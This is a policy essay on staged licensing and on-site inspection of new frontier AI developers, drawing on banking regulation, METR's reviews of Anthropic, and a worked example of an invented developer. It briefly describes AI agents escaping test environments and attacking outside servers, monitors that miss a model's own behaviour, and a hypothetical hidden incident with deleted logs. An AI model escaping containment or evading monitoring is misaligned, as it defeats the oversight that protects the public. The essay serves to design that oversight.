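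Near misses and drills give a regulator much more evidence than a clean record alone. Suppose inspectors secretly plant 60 faults during the three years and the company's staff catch all of them. By the same 3/*n* rule, staff probably miss fewer than 5% of faults like these. Suppose the company also records ten real containment faults, all caught in time. If staff catch at least 95% of such faults, then for every ten they caught, they missed about half a fault at most. Over the three years, that is an accident rate of at most roughly 1.5% a month, compared with the limit of 8% from the clean record alone.

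This estimate is rough, since ten is a small number and real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones. The estimate also creates a bad incentive, because a company looks safer if it reports five near misses than if it reports ten. The regulator should penalise a company for hiding a near miss, not for having one. A newcomer that reports none may be excellent at avoiding them or poor at detecting them, and a few drills would help show which.

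Inspections can find a weakness, such as an alarm that nobody receives or a former employee's account that still works, before anything has gone wrong. An inspector who sent a model forbidden test requests every week, by every route customers can use, might have found a gap like the one in Anthropic's classifier within days.

### What outside reviewers can establish now

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an inspection depends on access. In May, METR (2026) published its review of part of the company's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from a model automating research. METR, which had the report and some non-public material, found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.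 It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report.

METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from models pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because Anthropic's models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

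So reviewers who see only documents can test an argument and find what it leaves out. Jurkovic and colleagues could also compare the internal report with the public one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared, but they could not search the logs to check whether those examples were typical. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

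A regulator learns little about a company from a finding that its model is safe because it is weak, and the finding stops applying when the company trains a stronger model. A reviewer who reports low risk should have to state how much of that judgement depends on the model's weakness. The regulator should then disregard that part at the next capability milestone.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found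 it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and allowed that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. An outsider with only the public version could not have known how close the company was to the line.

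Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason to keep it from the public, but not from a regulator. A licence should therefore entitle the regulator to the unredacted findings and let the company argue only about what gets published.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too general for anybody to verify or disprove, and that reviewers should focus on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. She is right about broad claims, such as the claim that a model is aligned, but inspectors can still check narrower ones. For example, a licence could require the developer to state that no agent in a given cluster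 can reach the internet, or that monitors cover every internal use of a model. Inspectors could test both claims in a day or two.

### Inspecting an AI developer

The case for placing inspectors inside the company is that danger can appear long before a model is finished. Outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can judge by testing the model alone. Apollo, a safety research group, has an interest in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the attack supports the argument.

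One model is the nuclear industry, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally bases at least two resident inspectors at each operating American plant. By law, the owner must give them office space and immediate access to the site, and its employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

An AI developer's resident inspectors would need similar rights over its computer systems. They should be able to read the original logs of training runs, agents' actions, alarms and weight access without asking the team concerned. They should also be able to attend safety meetings and interview any employee without a manager present. The staff under inspection should not be able to see which logs an inspector has opened, because that would warn them just as announcing a visit would. But inspectors should not be able to copy the weights or change a system, because anyone who stole an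 inspector's password could then do the same.

People cannot read all of these logs. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. At one minute each, an inspector would need about 4,000 years of full-time work to read them. Anthropic used an automatic scan to pick out 9.2 million transcripts and had Claude review those. The review found no further cases of similar or worse severity. An inspector should run a separate search with a different model, because Claude might miss the same behaviour in its own transcripts that the company's monitors missed. The inspector should also check that the collection of transcripts is complete, because Anthropic's first one was not.

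The bank timetable is too slow for a company that may train several models in a year. Under an 18-month provisional licence, the regulator could carry out a limited inspection within three months and a full one by month nine, so that the developer could fix any faults before applying for a full licence at month 12. The regulator could carry out a second full inspection while it considered the application. It would also hold monthly calls with the developer between inspections, and at least one visit every six months should be unannounced. An inspector might repeat the surprise shutdown drill, or ask an engineer to show every account that can access the weights.

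Some inspections should depend on events instead of dates. Most of these triggers have a counterpart in the FDIC's warning signs:

| Event | Why it matters | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Users, agents or training compute reach ten times the level at the last full inspection | Controls that worked at the old size may fail at the new one | Full inspection within a month |
| The developer changes its approved plan, for example by adopting a new training method | Earlier evidence may no longer apply | Limited inspection within two weeks |
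| Staff decide to continue after a serious alarm | They may have misjudged it | Inspectors review the logs within three days |
| A safety head leaves, or several safety staff leave within a month | The company may be losing skills or ignoring advice | Private interviews within a week |
| The developer has less than six months' cash | Managers may be tempted to skip checks | Monthly check of the closure reserve and the list of weights |
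| A record turns out to be incomplete | Other failures may be missing too | Inspectors search the wider records themselves |

The third trigger would have mattered at OpenAI. Inspectors with three days to respond to the alarm of 27 June would have looked at the logs by 30 June, a week before OpenAI restarted the test and 11 days before the main attack on Hugging Face began. They might have made the same mistake as the staff on call, but they would have had no company deadline to meet. Under a schedule based only on dates, an inspection would have fallen in that period only by chance.

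Triggers based on numbers give companies a reason to stay just below them. A developer could grow ninefold without triggering a review before the next routine visit. Inspectors should therefore be free to start a review without a trigger, as the PRA can when it has an emerging concern.

### Too few inspectors

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that a team of six received company equipment and a place to work. A newcomer is much smaller than Anthropic, but two resident inspectors, plus two full inspections a year by six people for four weeks each, would still take about three full-time inspectors, so ten newcomers would need about 30.

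Few people have the skills for this work, and every inspector assigned to a newcomer is one fewer at an established company with a stronger model. A schedule based only on each company's age could send 30 inspectors to small companies while the most dangerous models got a visit every 18 months. The regulator should assign inspectors first by what each company's models can do, and then give newcomers more attention than established companies with similarly capable models. If a newcomer's model is far behind the frontier, visits and remote access to the company's logs may be enough.

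Standard tests would help too. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. An inspector who runs the same containment test at five companies works faster than one who designs a new test for each, and can compare the results. But companies will learn to pass a test they have seen before, so part of it has to change every time.

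### Inspectors who become too close

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators and compared them with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

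The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. It supports writing inspectors' access into the licence. The complaint about closeness is fair but proves less than Gyges suggests, since METR has twice published findings awkward for Anthropic: that Anthropic's report was inadequate and that the company had probably understated how fast its research was accelerating. Friendly reviewers might still have softened other findings that outsiders cannot see.

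Evaluators' financial ties to developers are a separate problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess. But Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that another of the company's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation work directly, although it would prefer pooled or government funding. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. A licensing law could set those standards, and a levy on all developers could pay the inspectors.

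Public employees can also become too close to the companies they supervise. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of large banks. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks they watched, and one employee told him they saw this happen within three weeks of starting the job. Replacing residents every year, as suggested earlier for outside assessors, is therefore not enough. Residents should gather evidence, but a visiting team that has never worked at the company should do the full inspections and write the conclusions. The regulator should record any disagreement between the two groups, since residents who are always more lenient than visitors have probably been there too long.

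### When to ease off

The FDIC's experience suggests that the end of closer supervision is dangerous. A developer that gets its full licence after 18 months will probably want to expand at once, and may have held back its boldest plans until the inspectors left. Suppose it serves 10,000 users for 17 months, then a million in the month after its limits end. About 85% of its total user-months come from that last month, when slow harms have had no time to appear. A fast-growing bank has a similar problem, because most of its loans are too new to have gone bad.

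A better rule would therefore tie inspections to growth for every fully licensed developer, old or new. After any tenfold expansion, the company would have a full inspection every six months until it had passed three in a row at roughly its new size, then one every year. The regulator should not reduce inspections on the day it grants the full licence, or keep a company under newcomer conditions for seven years because of its age. Under this rule, a developer that stayed small would reach the yearly schedule quickly, while a phone maker that suddenly built a frontier model would face close inspection however long it had been in business.

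Three inspections at the new size would take about 18 months, long enough to cover at least one new model and some turnover among the safety staff. They would not prove that accidents are rare. A company that grows tenfold every year would never move to yearly inspections, which is reasonable, because its inspectors would never have seen it run for long at its current size.

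## Would staged licences keep new developers out?

American banking provides the best evidence on whether rules for newcomers deter them. According to Jones and colleagues, regulators issued 3,870 new bank charters from 1985 to 2009 and very few afterwards. Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, counted an average of more than 130 new banks a year from 1976 to 2009, but only four from 2010 to 2015. The fall came just after the FDIC lengthened its newcomer period to seven years and as Congress passed many new banking rules, but near-zero interest rates and a weak economy may also have contributed.

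### How much of the fall was due to regulation?

Adams and Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, tried to separate these causes. Their model estimates how likely new banks are to open in each of about 3,100 counties each year, based on short-term interest rates, population and income. A version covering 1999 onward adds unemployment and residents' credit records. Another variable marks the years from 2010 onward to capture whatever else changed after the crisis, including regulation.

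For 2006, before the crisis, the model predicts 136 new banks, close to the actual 145. With the economy of 2013 and the post-crisis variable switched off, it predicts 34. Low interest rates and weak demand would therefore have cut the number of new banks by 75% without any change in regulation. In most other versions of the model, this fall is between 61% and 86%. With the economy of 2006 and the post-crisis variable switched on, the model predicts nine new banks, a fall of 94%.

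The two percentages add up to more than 100% because either cause alone could have deterred the same founder. If a quarter of founders would go ahead despite the economy and 6% despite everything else, only about 1.5% would go ahead despite both. The post-crisis variable also captures things other than regulation, such as investors' fear of another crash. Adams and Gramlich therefore concluded that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from 0% to 93% of the fall.

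They doubt that rules for new banks were the main cause, because established banks also stopped expanding into new areas. National banks provide another clue. The seven-year period applied only to state-chartered banks that the FDIC supervised, while the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters national banks. OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026) lists applications and approvals for each year, which give these averages:

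| Period | Applications a year | Approvals a year | FDIC's newcomer period for state banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2008 | 47 | 37 | Three years |
| 2010–2015 | 3 | 2 | Seven years |
| 2016–2019 | 3 | 2 | Three years from April 2016 |
| 2020–2024 | 7 | 3 | Three years |
| January 2025 to 5 August 2026 | 25 | 13 | Three years |

New national banks almost disappeared too, although the longer period did not apply to them.

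*The Entry, Performance, and Risk Profile of De Novo Banks* (Lee and Yom, 2016) covers the 1,042 community banks that opened between 2000 and 2008. Founders preferred large, growing counties and places where mergers had removed local banks, which fits the view that demand matters a great deal. More than 100 banks a year opened while the three-year period of closer supervision was in force, so the supervision did not stop founders when banking was attractive. The paper does not separate the effects of regulation and the economy on the later fall in new banks.

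Lee and Yom's figures also show the harm that licensing too freely or too strictly can do. Of the new banks, 133 (12.8%) failed, compared with 4.9% of small established ones, and those 133 failures cost an estimated $8.9 billion. But 634 of the new banks were still open in September 2015, with $214 billion of loans. Regulators strict enough to prevent all the failures would probably have kept out many of these survivors.

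Later events weakened the case that low interest rates were the main cause. The FDIC's *De Novo Banks* (2016) argued that if Adams and Gramlich's model was accurate, new charters should rise as interest rates returned to normal. Rates passed 5% in 2023, yet only nine banks received charters that year. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson's *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (2026) examined 1960 to 2023 and found that technology had the largest effect, probably because online banking lets big banks reach distant customers cheaply.

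Their model suggests that a large cut in both regulation and starting capital would add about 13 new banks a year, although their conclusion gives five or six. Either figure is small compared with the average of 185 new banks a year from 1960 to 2006. However, they measured regulation by the number of pages in the Federal Register, which covers every industry. They measured technology by national spending on computers and software, which has grown for decades, so some of the effect they attribute to technology may come from other long-term trends.

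### What happened after 2016?

Interest in new banks increased after the FDIC went back to three years in April 2016. The agency approved eight applications for deposit insurance in the year to October 2017, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Gruenberg* (2017). American Banker's *Floodgates open?* reported that the FDIC received 21 applications in the first nine months of 2018, more than twice the total for 2017. Of the 86 banks that opened in the 15 years from 2010, 44 opened between 2019 and 2022.

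Too much else changed for anyone to isolate the effect of the shorter period. Interest rates had begun to rise, and Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, expected this to bring more applications. The FDIC had been publishing new guidance since 2014, and it noticed growing interest before it changed the rule. In 2018 Jelena McWilliams became head of the FDIC, and Congress relaxed some banking rules. In *Remarks at the American Bankers Association Washington Summit*, Hill attributes most of the 2019–2022 increase to McWilliams's changes to the application process and the agency's attitude. Hill now runs the FDIC and used to work for McWilliams, so he is well informed but not neutral.

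A better test would have kept the seven-year newcomer period in some states and shortened it in others. The available evidence suggests that the length of the period was not the main reason fewer new banks opened, but it may still have deterred some founders.

### A barrier compared with what?

HM Treasury argues, by contrast, that a provisional licence helps newcomers. Some start-ups cannot meet every requirement for a full licence straight away. Without permission to operate, they cannot show that their business works, which makes it harder to raise money and hire the people they need to qualify. A provisional licence lets them do limited business and use the results to attract investors and staff.

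This argument assumes that the alternative is a full licence, as it is in British finance. Frontier AI developers in Britain and the United States currently need no licence, so a staged licence would be a new barrier. Suppose 20 companies want to enter, and the regulator rates four as more than 90% likely to be ready, eight as between 64% and 90% likely, and eight as less than 64% likely. Without licensing, all 20 could start. Under the thresholds in the earlier calculation, 12 could start with staged licensing, and four could start if only full licences existed.

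A government that has already decided to license developers should therefore offer staged licences. One still deciding whether to do so cannot use the Treasury's argument to show that licensing would help newcomers. It would have to show that keeping out the eight weakest companies was worth the burden on the other 12.

### Do compliance costs weigh more on small firms?

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a plan for federal regulation that OpenAI published in June. In the plan, OpenAI promises to avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups. Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that the plan's audits and tests would still act as a "tollbooth" when a start-up reaches the frontier. How much this would harm start-ups depends on the threshold at which the audits and tests become mandatory and who pays for them.

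Nobody has published the cost of a staged AI licence, but the conditions suggested so far allow a rough estimate for the 18-month provisional period. The estimate uses assumed figures for salaries, fees and returns.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Nine people at $700,000 a year each | $9.5 million |
| Inspectors | Three people at $400,000 a year each | $1.8 million |
| Outside testing | Safety tests and attempts to break into the network | $3 million |
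| Closure reserve | Lost return of 15% a year on $20 million | $4.5 million |
| **Total** | | **$18.8 million** |

The total is about 11% of the cost of a $170 million training run of 10²⁶ operations. At the same price per operation, a run of Grok 4's estimated size would cost about $560 million, and the share would fall to 3%. For a developer spending $10 billion over three years, the level at which the FRONTIER Act's top tier begins, the total would be about 0.4% of spending over 18 months. But it would be more than the cost of a $17 million run of 10²⁵ operations.

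Licensing costs weigh more on small firms, but they are unlikely to stop a company that can afford a frontier training run. The burden is heaviest for a developer that starts with a smaller model. The regulator could reduce it by matching the size of the required safety team and the number of inspections to the developer's first model. A responsible developer would also pay for some of this security and testing even if no licence were required.

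### Is delay worse than the direct cost?

OpenAI's plan would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluate the most capable models before release. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Delay matters because a model's commercial lead disappears quickly. If the compute needed for a given performance falls tenfold a year, a rival could match a newcomer's $170 million model for about $96 million after a three-month delay. The newcomer would lose $74 million of its lead, about four times the estimated compliance bill. Even if the compute needed only halved each year, the loss would be about $27 million.

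A two-week review would cost about $14 million on the tenfold assumption. This supports doing most of the review work before the developer reaches a hold point. It also suggests that how quickly the regulator decides should concern a newcomer more than the fees. A newcomer falls less far behind its rivals if they face similar reviews.

### Would incumbents write the rules?

When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for licensing at a US Senate hearing in May 2023, critics suspected that the leading companies wanted protection from competitors. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued later that year that big companies were exaggerating the dangers of AI to win rules that would hurt open-source rivals. Some supporters of licensing take the problem seriously. In *Paper launch*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's introduction to a 2023 paper on frontier regulation, a contributor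 to the paper accepted that licensing could protect market leaders and that companies had too much influence over the debate.

Khan describes how even a neutral law could put new developers at a disadvantage. CAISI would develop its tests with the leading developers and rely partly on their measurements, so those companies would help decide which abilities count as dangerous and what evidence is good enough. A newcomer with a different kind of model might fail a test designed around its rivals' products. Many of the regulator's experts would also come from the leading companies.

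Keeping the companies out altogether is unrealistic because they have much of the expertise. Khan would let them contribute, but the public body would publish its methods, get independent checks and write the final version. Khan adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government staff could assess the models directly, which may be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors.

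The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's post suggests strengthening competition rules and holding developers liable for some harms even when they have complied with their licences. Liability would stop companies from treating the licence as a formality, but it would be a weaker threat to a newcomer with little money than to an incumbent with billions.

Incumbents could also benefit from conditions that apply only to new companies. If the law gave every existing developer a full licence when it took effect, a newcomer would face hold points for a model that its larger rivals could train without them. Established companies would then have a reason to lobby for strict conditions. Defining "new" by capability milestones, as proposed earlier, would remove much of that advantage.

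### Would developers move abroad?

In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety, would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that moving would achieve nothing because the bill applied to any covered company doing business in California. Neither claim was tested, because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

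Wiener's reply is persuasive for a developer that needs customers in a large market. It is less persuasive for a small country, whose customers a company may be willing to lose, and for a newcomer that has not yet hired many people or signed a long contract for computing. A licence covering only models trained inside the country would give developers a reason to move abroad. A licence that also covered models sold there would remove most of that reason, but the regulator would have little control over theft or accidents during training abroad. The regulator could accept inspections by a foreign regulator with similar standards.

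### Remedies and what they give up

A fixed deadline protects newcomers from an indecisive regulator, but the regulator can meet it and still keep them waiting longer. The FDIC aims to decide on deposit insurance within 120 days. According to the FDIC's *Transparency & Accountability*, it met that goal for six of its nine approvals in 2019, with an average of 111 days. But the clock started only when the application was substantially complete. From the day the FDIC first received the application, the average was 176 days. *Transparency & Accountability* gives an average of 238 days from first receipt for 2020, when only seven of 15 approvals met the goal.

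Under the FDIC's *Revised Procedures for Processing Federal Deposit Insurance Applications* (2026), qualifying applicants get a conditional authorisation within 120 days of the FDIC receiving their application, and final approval within the next 12 months. Chorazak, Freas and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Charter Update*, warn that this makes founders do more of the work before they apply, since they need qualified managers and a complete plan when they file. An AI developer might likewise have to pay a safety team for months before it could apply. Making the conditional decision based on the plan, before the company hired the whole team, would reduce this upfront cost.

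How much a deadline reduces safety depends mainly on what happens if the regulator misses it. Under OpenAI's rule for missed deadlines, eight of the banks approved in 2020 could have opened before the FDIC had finished examining them, and so might some of the ten applicants that withdrew. Khan points out that such a rule is weakest when the regulator is busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. Keeping the hold in place after a missed deadline, as proposed earlier, reduces safety much less, though reviewers may still rush.

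Published criteria save newcomers from guessing what a regulator requires and place no burden on them. A consultant told Seay and Mangulabnan (2026) that bank regulators should list the common faults that cause applications to fail. When a new bank asks to change its business plan, a US law passed in July requires the regulator to decide within a set period, give reasons for any refusal and suggest changes that would allow approval (Miller, 2026). An AI regulator could do the same and publish its past reasons for refusal, as long as it kept some test questions secret. It would also need to be free to reject a developer that had made every suggested change if new evidence showed a danger.

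Regulator-funded testing would remove the toll that Khan describes. On the estimates above, inspectors and outside tests cost $4.8 million per newcomer, or about $32 million a year for ten newcomers. That is roughly a third of the $100 million a year that Khan says an earlier draft of the federal bill implied for CAISI. The levy suggested earlier for inspectors could also fund the tests, and the largest companies would contribute most if it were based on each developer's spending. But free testing would attract weak applicants and take inspectors away from stronger models. The regulator could pay for the first round and charge for repeat tests, which would also discourage developers from relying on it for their routine testing.

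A right of appeal would help a newcomer that the regulator had treated unfairly, but only if there was a decision to challenge. The FDIC did not deny any applications for deposit insurance in 2019 or 2020, but 13 applicants withdrew and the FDIC returned four applications. An AI developer should therefore be able to demand a written decision. Appeals take up experts' time, and the prospect of one may make officials too willing to approve a doubtful model. A judge may not understand the technical evidence. To limit these risks, appeals could go to a panel with technical members. The panel could order a fresh review by different staff but could not release a hold point itself, and existing limits would remain until the review was finished.

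The most useful remedy would be to apply the same hold points to incumbents that make a large jump, such as a tenfold increase in training compute or the first crossing of a capability milestone. This would reduce the incumbents' advantage and give them a reason to oppose needlessly harsh conditions. It would also cover larger risks. Lee and Yom note that the failure of one large institution, IndyMac, cost over $12 billion, more than all 133 failed newcomers in their study cost combined.

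The remedy would use inspectors who might otherwise examine a newcomer, and it could delay a company with better security than its rivals. An incumbent could skip checks it had recently passed, such as a shutdown drill on the same computing cluster, but it would still need new evidence about the model. If inspectors were scarce, the earlier rule of inspecting the most capable models first would sometimes make the newcomer wait.

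## How would the conditions work together for one new developer?

Larkfield is an invented AI developer with 250 staff, $3 billion from investors, no revenue and no experience of large models. It plans a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. On 60,000 rented chips, at the speed and price assumed earlier, the run would take about 96 days and cost about $350 million. Renting the chips all year would cost $1.3 billion, and the staff would cost another $175 million at $700,000 each. At that rate, Larkfield would have enough money left for about six more months at the end of an 18-month provisional licence.

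### A licence in five stages

| Stage | Permitted compute for one model | Permitted use | Required staff | Inspections | Release criteria | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set-up | 10²⁴ operations | Isolated tests | Heads of safety and security, independent safety officer, two outside directors | Limited inspection | Outside team fails to steal dummy weights; surprise shutdown works; trustee confirms the closure reserve | Month 3 |
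| 2. Pilot | 2 × 10²⁵ | Isolated tests, then staff, then 50 vetted businesses | Add head of testing and five duty officers | Two resident inspectors; unannounced visit | Pilot performs as forecast; staff catch planted faults; safety case for the main run | Month 6 |
| 3. Main run | 2 × 10²⁶ | Isolated tests of the new model; pilot service continues | As before, with a trained deputy for every post | Tests of a saved copy every 12 days; full inspection in month 9 | Full tests of the finished model; safety case for staff use | Month 10 |
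| 4. Limited use | No further large run | Staff, then 50 vetted businesses and 10,000 other users | Add head of misuse detection | Unannounced visit | Developer detects and fixes problems in service; applies for a full licence | Month 12 |
| 5. Decision | No further large run | Up to 100,000 users | As before | Second full inspection | Regulator accepts the evidence for a full licence | Month 18 |

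Each stage ends at a hold point, and the moves to staff use and to outside customers are hold points too. If Larkfield misses a stage's expiry date, it must go back to the previous stage's limits until it meets the criteria. The whole licence lapses if Larkfield has not applied for a full one by month 12. It may not publish weights at any stage.

The pilot is a tenth the size of the main run, so it would take about ten days and cost $35 million. It gives the regulator a forecast to check and a chance to see how Larkfield's staff handle a real model. Established developers have already trained models larger than Larkfield's main one, so the regulator's doubts are mostly about the company.

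### When should Larkfield advance?

At each hold point, the regulator can let Larkfield advance or hold it back, say for three months. Let *p* be the chance that Larkfield is unready (in earlier sections, *p* was the chance that a company was ready). *H* is the expected harm if an unready developer advances, and *D* is the cost of delaying a ready one. Advancing has an expected cost of *pH* and holding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*, so advancing is better when

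*p* < *D* / (*D* + *H*)

A three-month delay would waste about $324 million of chip rental and $44 million of wages. If the compute needed for the same performance falls tenfold a year, Larkfield's lead over rivals would also lose about $150 million in value. That makes *D* roughly $0.5 billion. This estimate is too high if Larkfield can use the chips for smaller experiments, and it leaves out what customers lose by waiting.

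If *H* is $20 billion, the regulator should let Larkfield advance only if the chance it is unready is below about 2.4%. No company without a track record could show that. If scope limits cut *H* to $2 billion, the threshold rises to 20%, so the regulator can admit a developer that has much less evidence that it is ready.

Limits also reduce what a ready developer gains by advancing. If they halve that gain, the threshold is 11% instead of 20%. If $5 billion of the $20 billion would come from theft of the weights during training, which customer limits do not affect, the threshold could not rise above 9%.

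The stages can also lower *p*. Suppose that Larkfield begins with a 20% chance of being unready, and that ready developers pass the tests at a hold point 95% of the time and unready ones 30% of the time. Passing once lowers the chance to about 7%. Passing a second, independent set of tests lowers it to 2.4%, just low enough for Larkfield to advance without the limits. If the second set misses the same problems as the first, the chance stays close to 7%.

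### What the rule leaves out

An expected harm of $20 billion could mean a 1% chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe. Nobody could undo such a catastrophe, so AI Futures Project argues in its plan for pacing American developers that assessors must judge these risks in advance. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) assumes that research cannot be undone either, because people who have learned to build bombs will always know how. Similarly, if a regulator made Larkfield delete a model, its engineers would still know how they trained it.

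Economists call the freedom to decide later a real option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, summarises the main result: a firm facing an irreversible investment with an uncertain payoff should generally require more than a positive expected value before it commits. So 2.4% is too lenient for steps the regulator cannot reverse.

The rule also compares only two choices, but a short test may be better than both. If *p* is 2%, the expected cost is $400 million for advancing and $490 million for a three-month hold, so the rule favours advancing. But two weeks of tests would cost a ready developer only about $90 million. If the tests are as accurate as those above, and the regulator imposes the three-month hold only on developers that fail, the expected cost is about $230 million.

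Splitting a decision into stages does not always create an option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites earlier work by Adner and Levinthal, who require a credible right to act later, a limited loss if things go badly, and a real decision at the end. Larkfield's scope limits are meant to limit the loss. But if officials would never refuse the main run after Larkfield had rented 60,000 chips, the pilot would not lead to a real decision.

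*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how fast society should adopt a technology while still learning about its risks. It finds that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. This supports small first steps for Larkfield even when rivals are improving quickly.

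*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) comes closer to a staged licence. In its model, a technology is either good or bad and nobody knows which. A company decides in each period how far to scale it up, and cannot scale it back down. People learn about the technology by using it on a larger scale, which risks harm, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, and may care less about the harm or gain more from success than society does.

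The regulator in this model sets a cap for each period based on how fast it would scale up the technology itself, using only its own information, and revises the cap as it learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case result across all the kinds of company they consider. In the model, a company that stays below the cap does so to keep the option of remaining small if bad news arrives, and this caution never leaves society worse off. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the regulator's policy is the only one with that worst-case guarantee that it would have no reason to abandon later. If the regulator did have a reason to abandon it, Larkfield might rent its chips early and count on the regulator to give way.

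The proofs assume that the company chooses its level of technology directly and cannot hide what the regulator would otherwise have learned at that level. An AI developer can break both assumptions. Larkfield does not know how capable its model will be, and it could hide an incident.

Finally, nobody knows the inputs well. If the true *D* could be anywhere from half to double its estimate, and the true *H* from a quarter to four times its estimate, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3% to 17%. AI Futures Project suggests averaging the estimates of several outside assessors, using the same weights for every company. This would make it harder to favour one developer, but the average would still be poor if all the assessors relied on the same weak evidence. The regulator should publish its range and check whether the decision changes within it.

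The FRONTIER Act, now before the US House of Representatives, contains a looser version of the rule for Larkfield. Verification organisations would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. That test includes the model's whole benefit, while the Larkfield rule includes only the benefit lost through a three-month delay. If the whole benefit were $10 billion and *H* were $20 billion, the bill's test would allow a 33% chance that the developer was unready, compared with 2.4% under the Larkfield rule.

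### A ready developer with a late reviewer

Larkfield finishes its pilot and submits good evidence at the start of month 6. The regulator should decide by the end of that month, but it has sent its reviewers to a larger company and takes three months longer.

The hold stays in place, and Larkfield loses about $0.5 billion. It can demand an explanation and go to court, but a court might take as long as the regulator. The pilot service may continue, which helps keep customers, but 50 businesses paying $1 million a year each would cover only about $12 million of the loss over the three months.

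The time limit fails badly here because the main run would now end in month 13, after the deadline for applying for a full licence. Larkfield's licence would lapse because its reviewer was late, even though each rule looks reasonable on its own. All the licence's deadlines should be extended by the length of any delay the regulator causes.

Moving the deadlines would let Larkfield keep its licence, but the delay would still use up its cash. It would reach the final decision with about three months' cash instead of six, low enough to trigger the monthly checks suggested earlier for developers short of money. The regulator could reduce this loss by keeping a few qualified reviewers on call. Even ten reviewers at $400,000 a year each would cost less than two days of Larkfield's idle chips.

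### A hidden incident

In month 10, while staff are testing the finished model, its agents escape from the test environment and reach a university's server. Engineers close the security gap and delete the logs. Larkfield does not mention the incident when it applies for permission to let staff use the model.

The compute cap and customer limits do not help here, because Larkfield has kept to both. Its clean record, already weak evidence by the earlier 3/*n* calculation, is now false. Release criteria that rely on the company's own test report also fail, just as the Bank of London's regulator accepted false evidence from the bank.

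The resident inspectors have the best chance of finding the incident, but only if a copy of the logs goes straight to storage that Larkfield's staff cannot change. Otherwise the regulator depends on the university noticing the incident, or on an employee trusting the protection from dismissal enough to report it.

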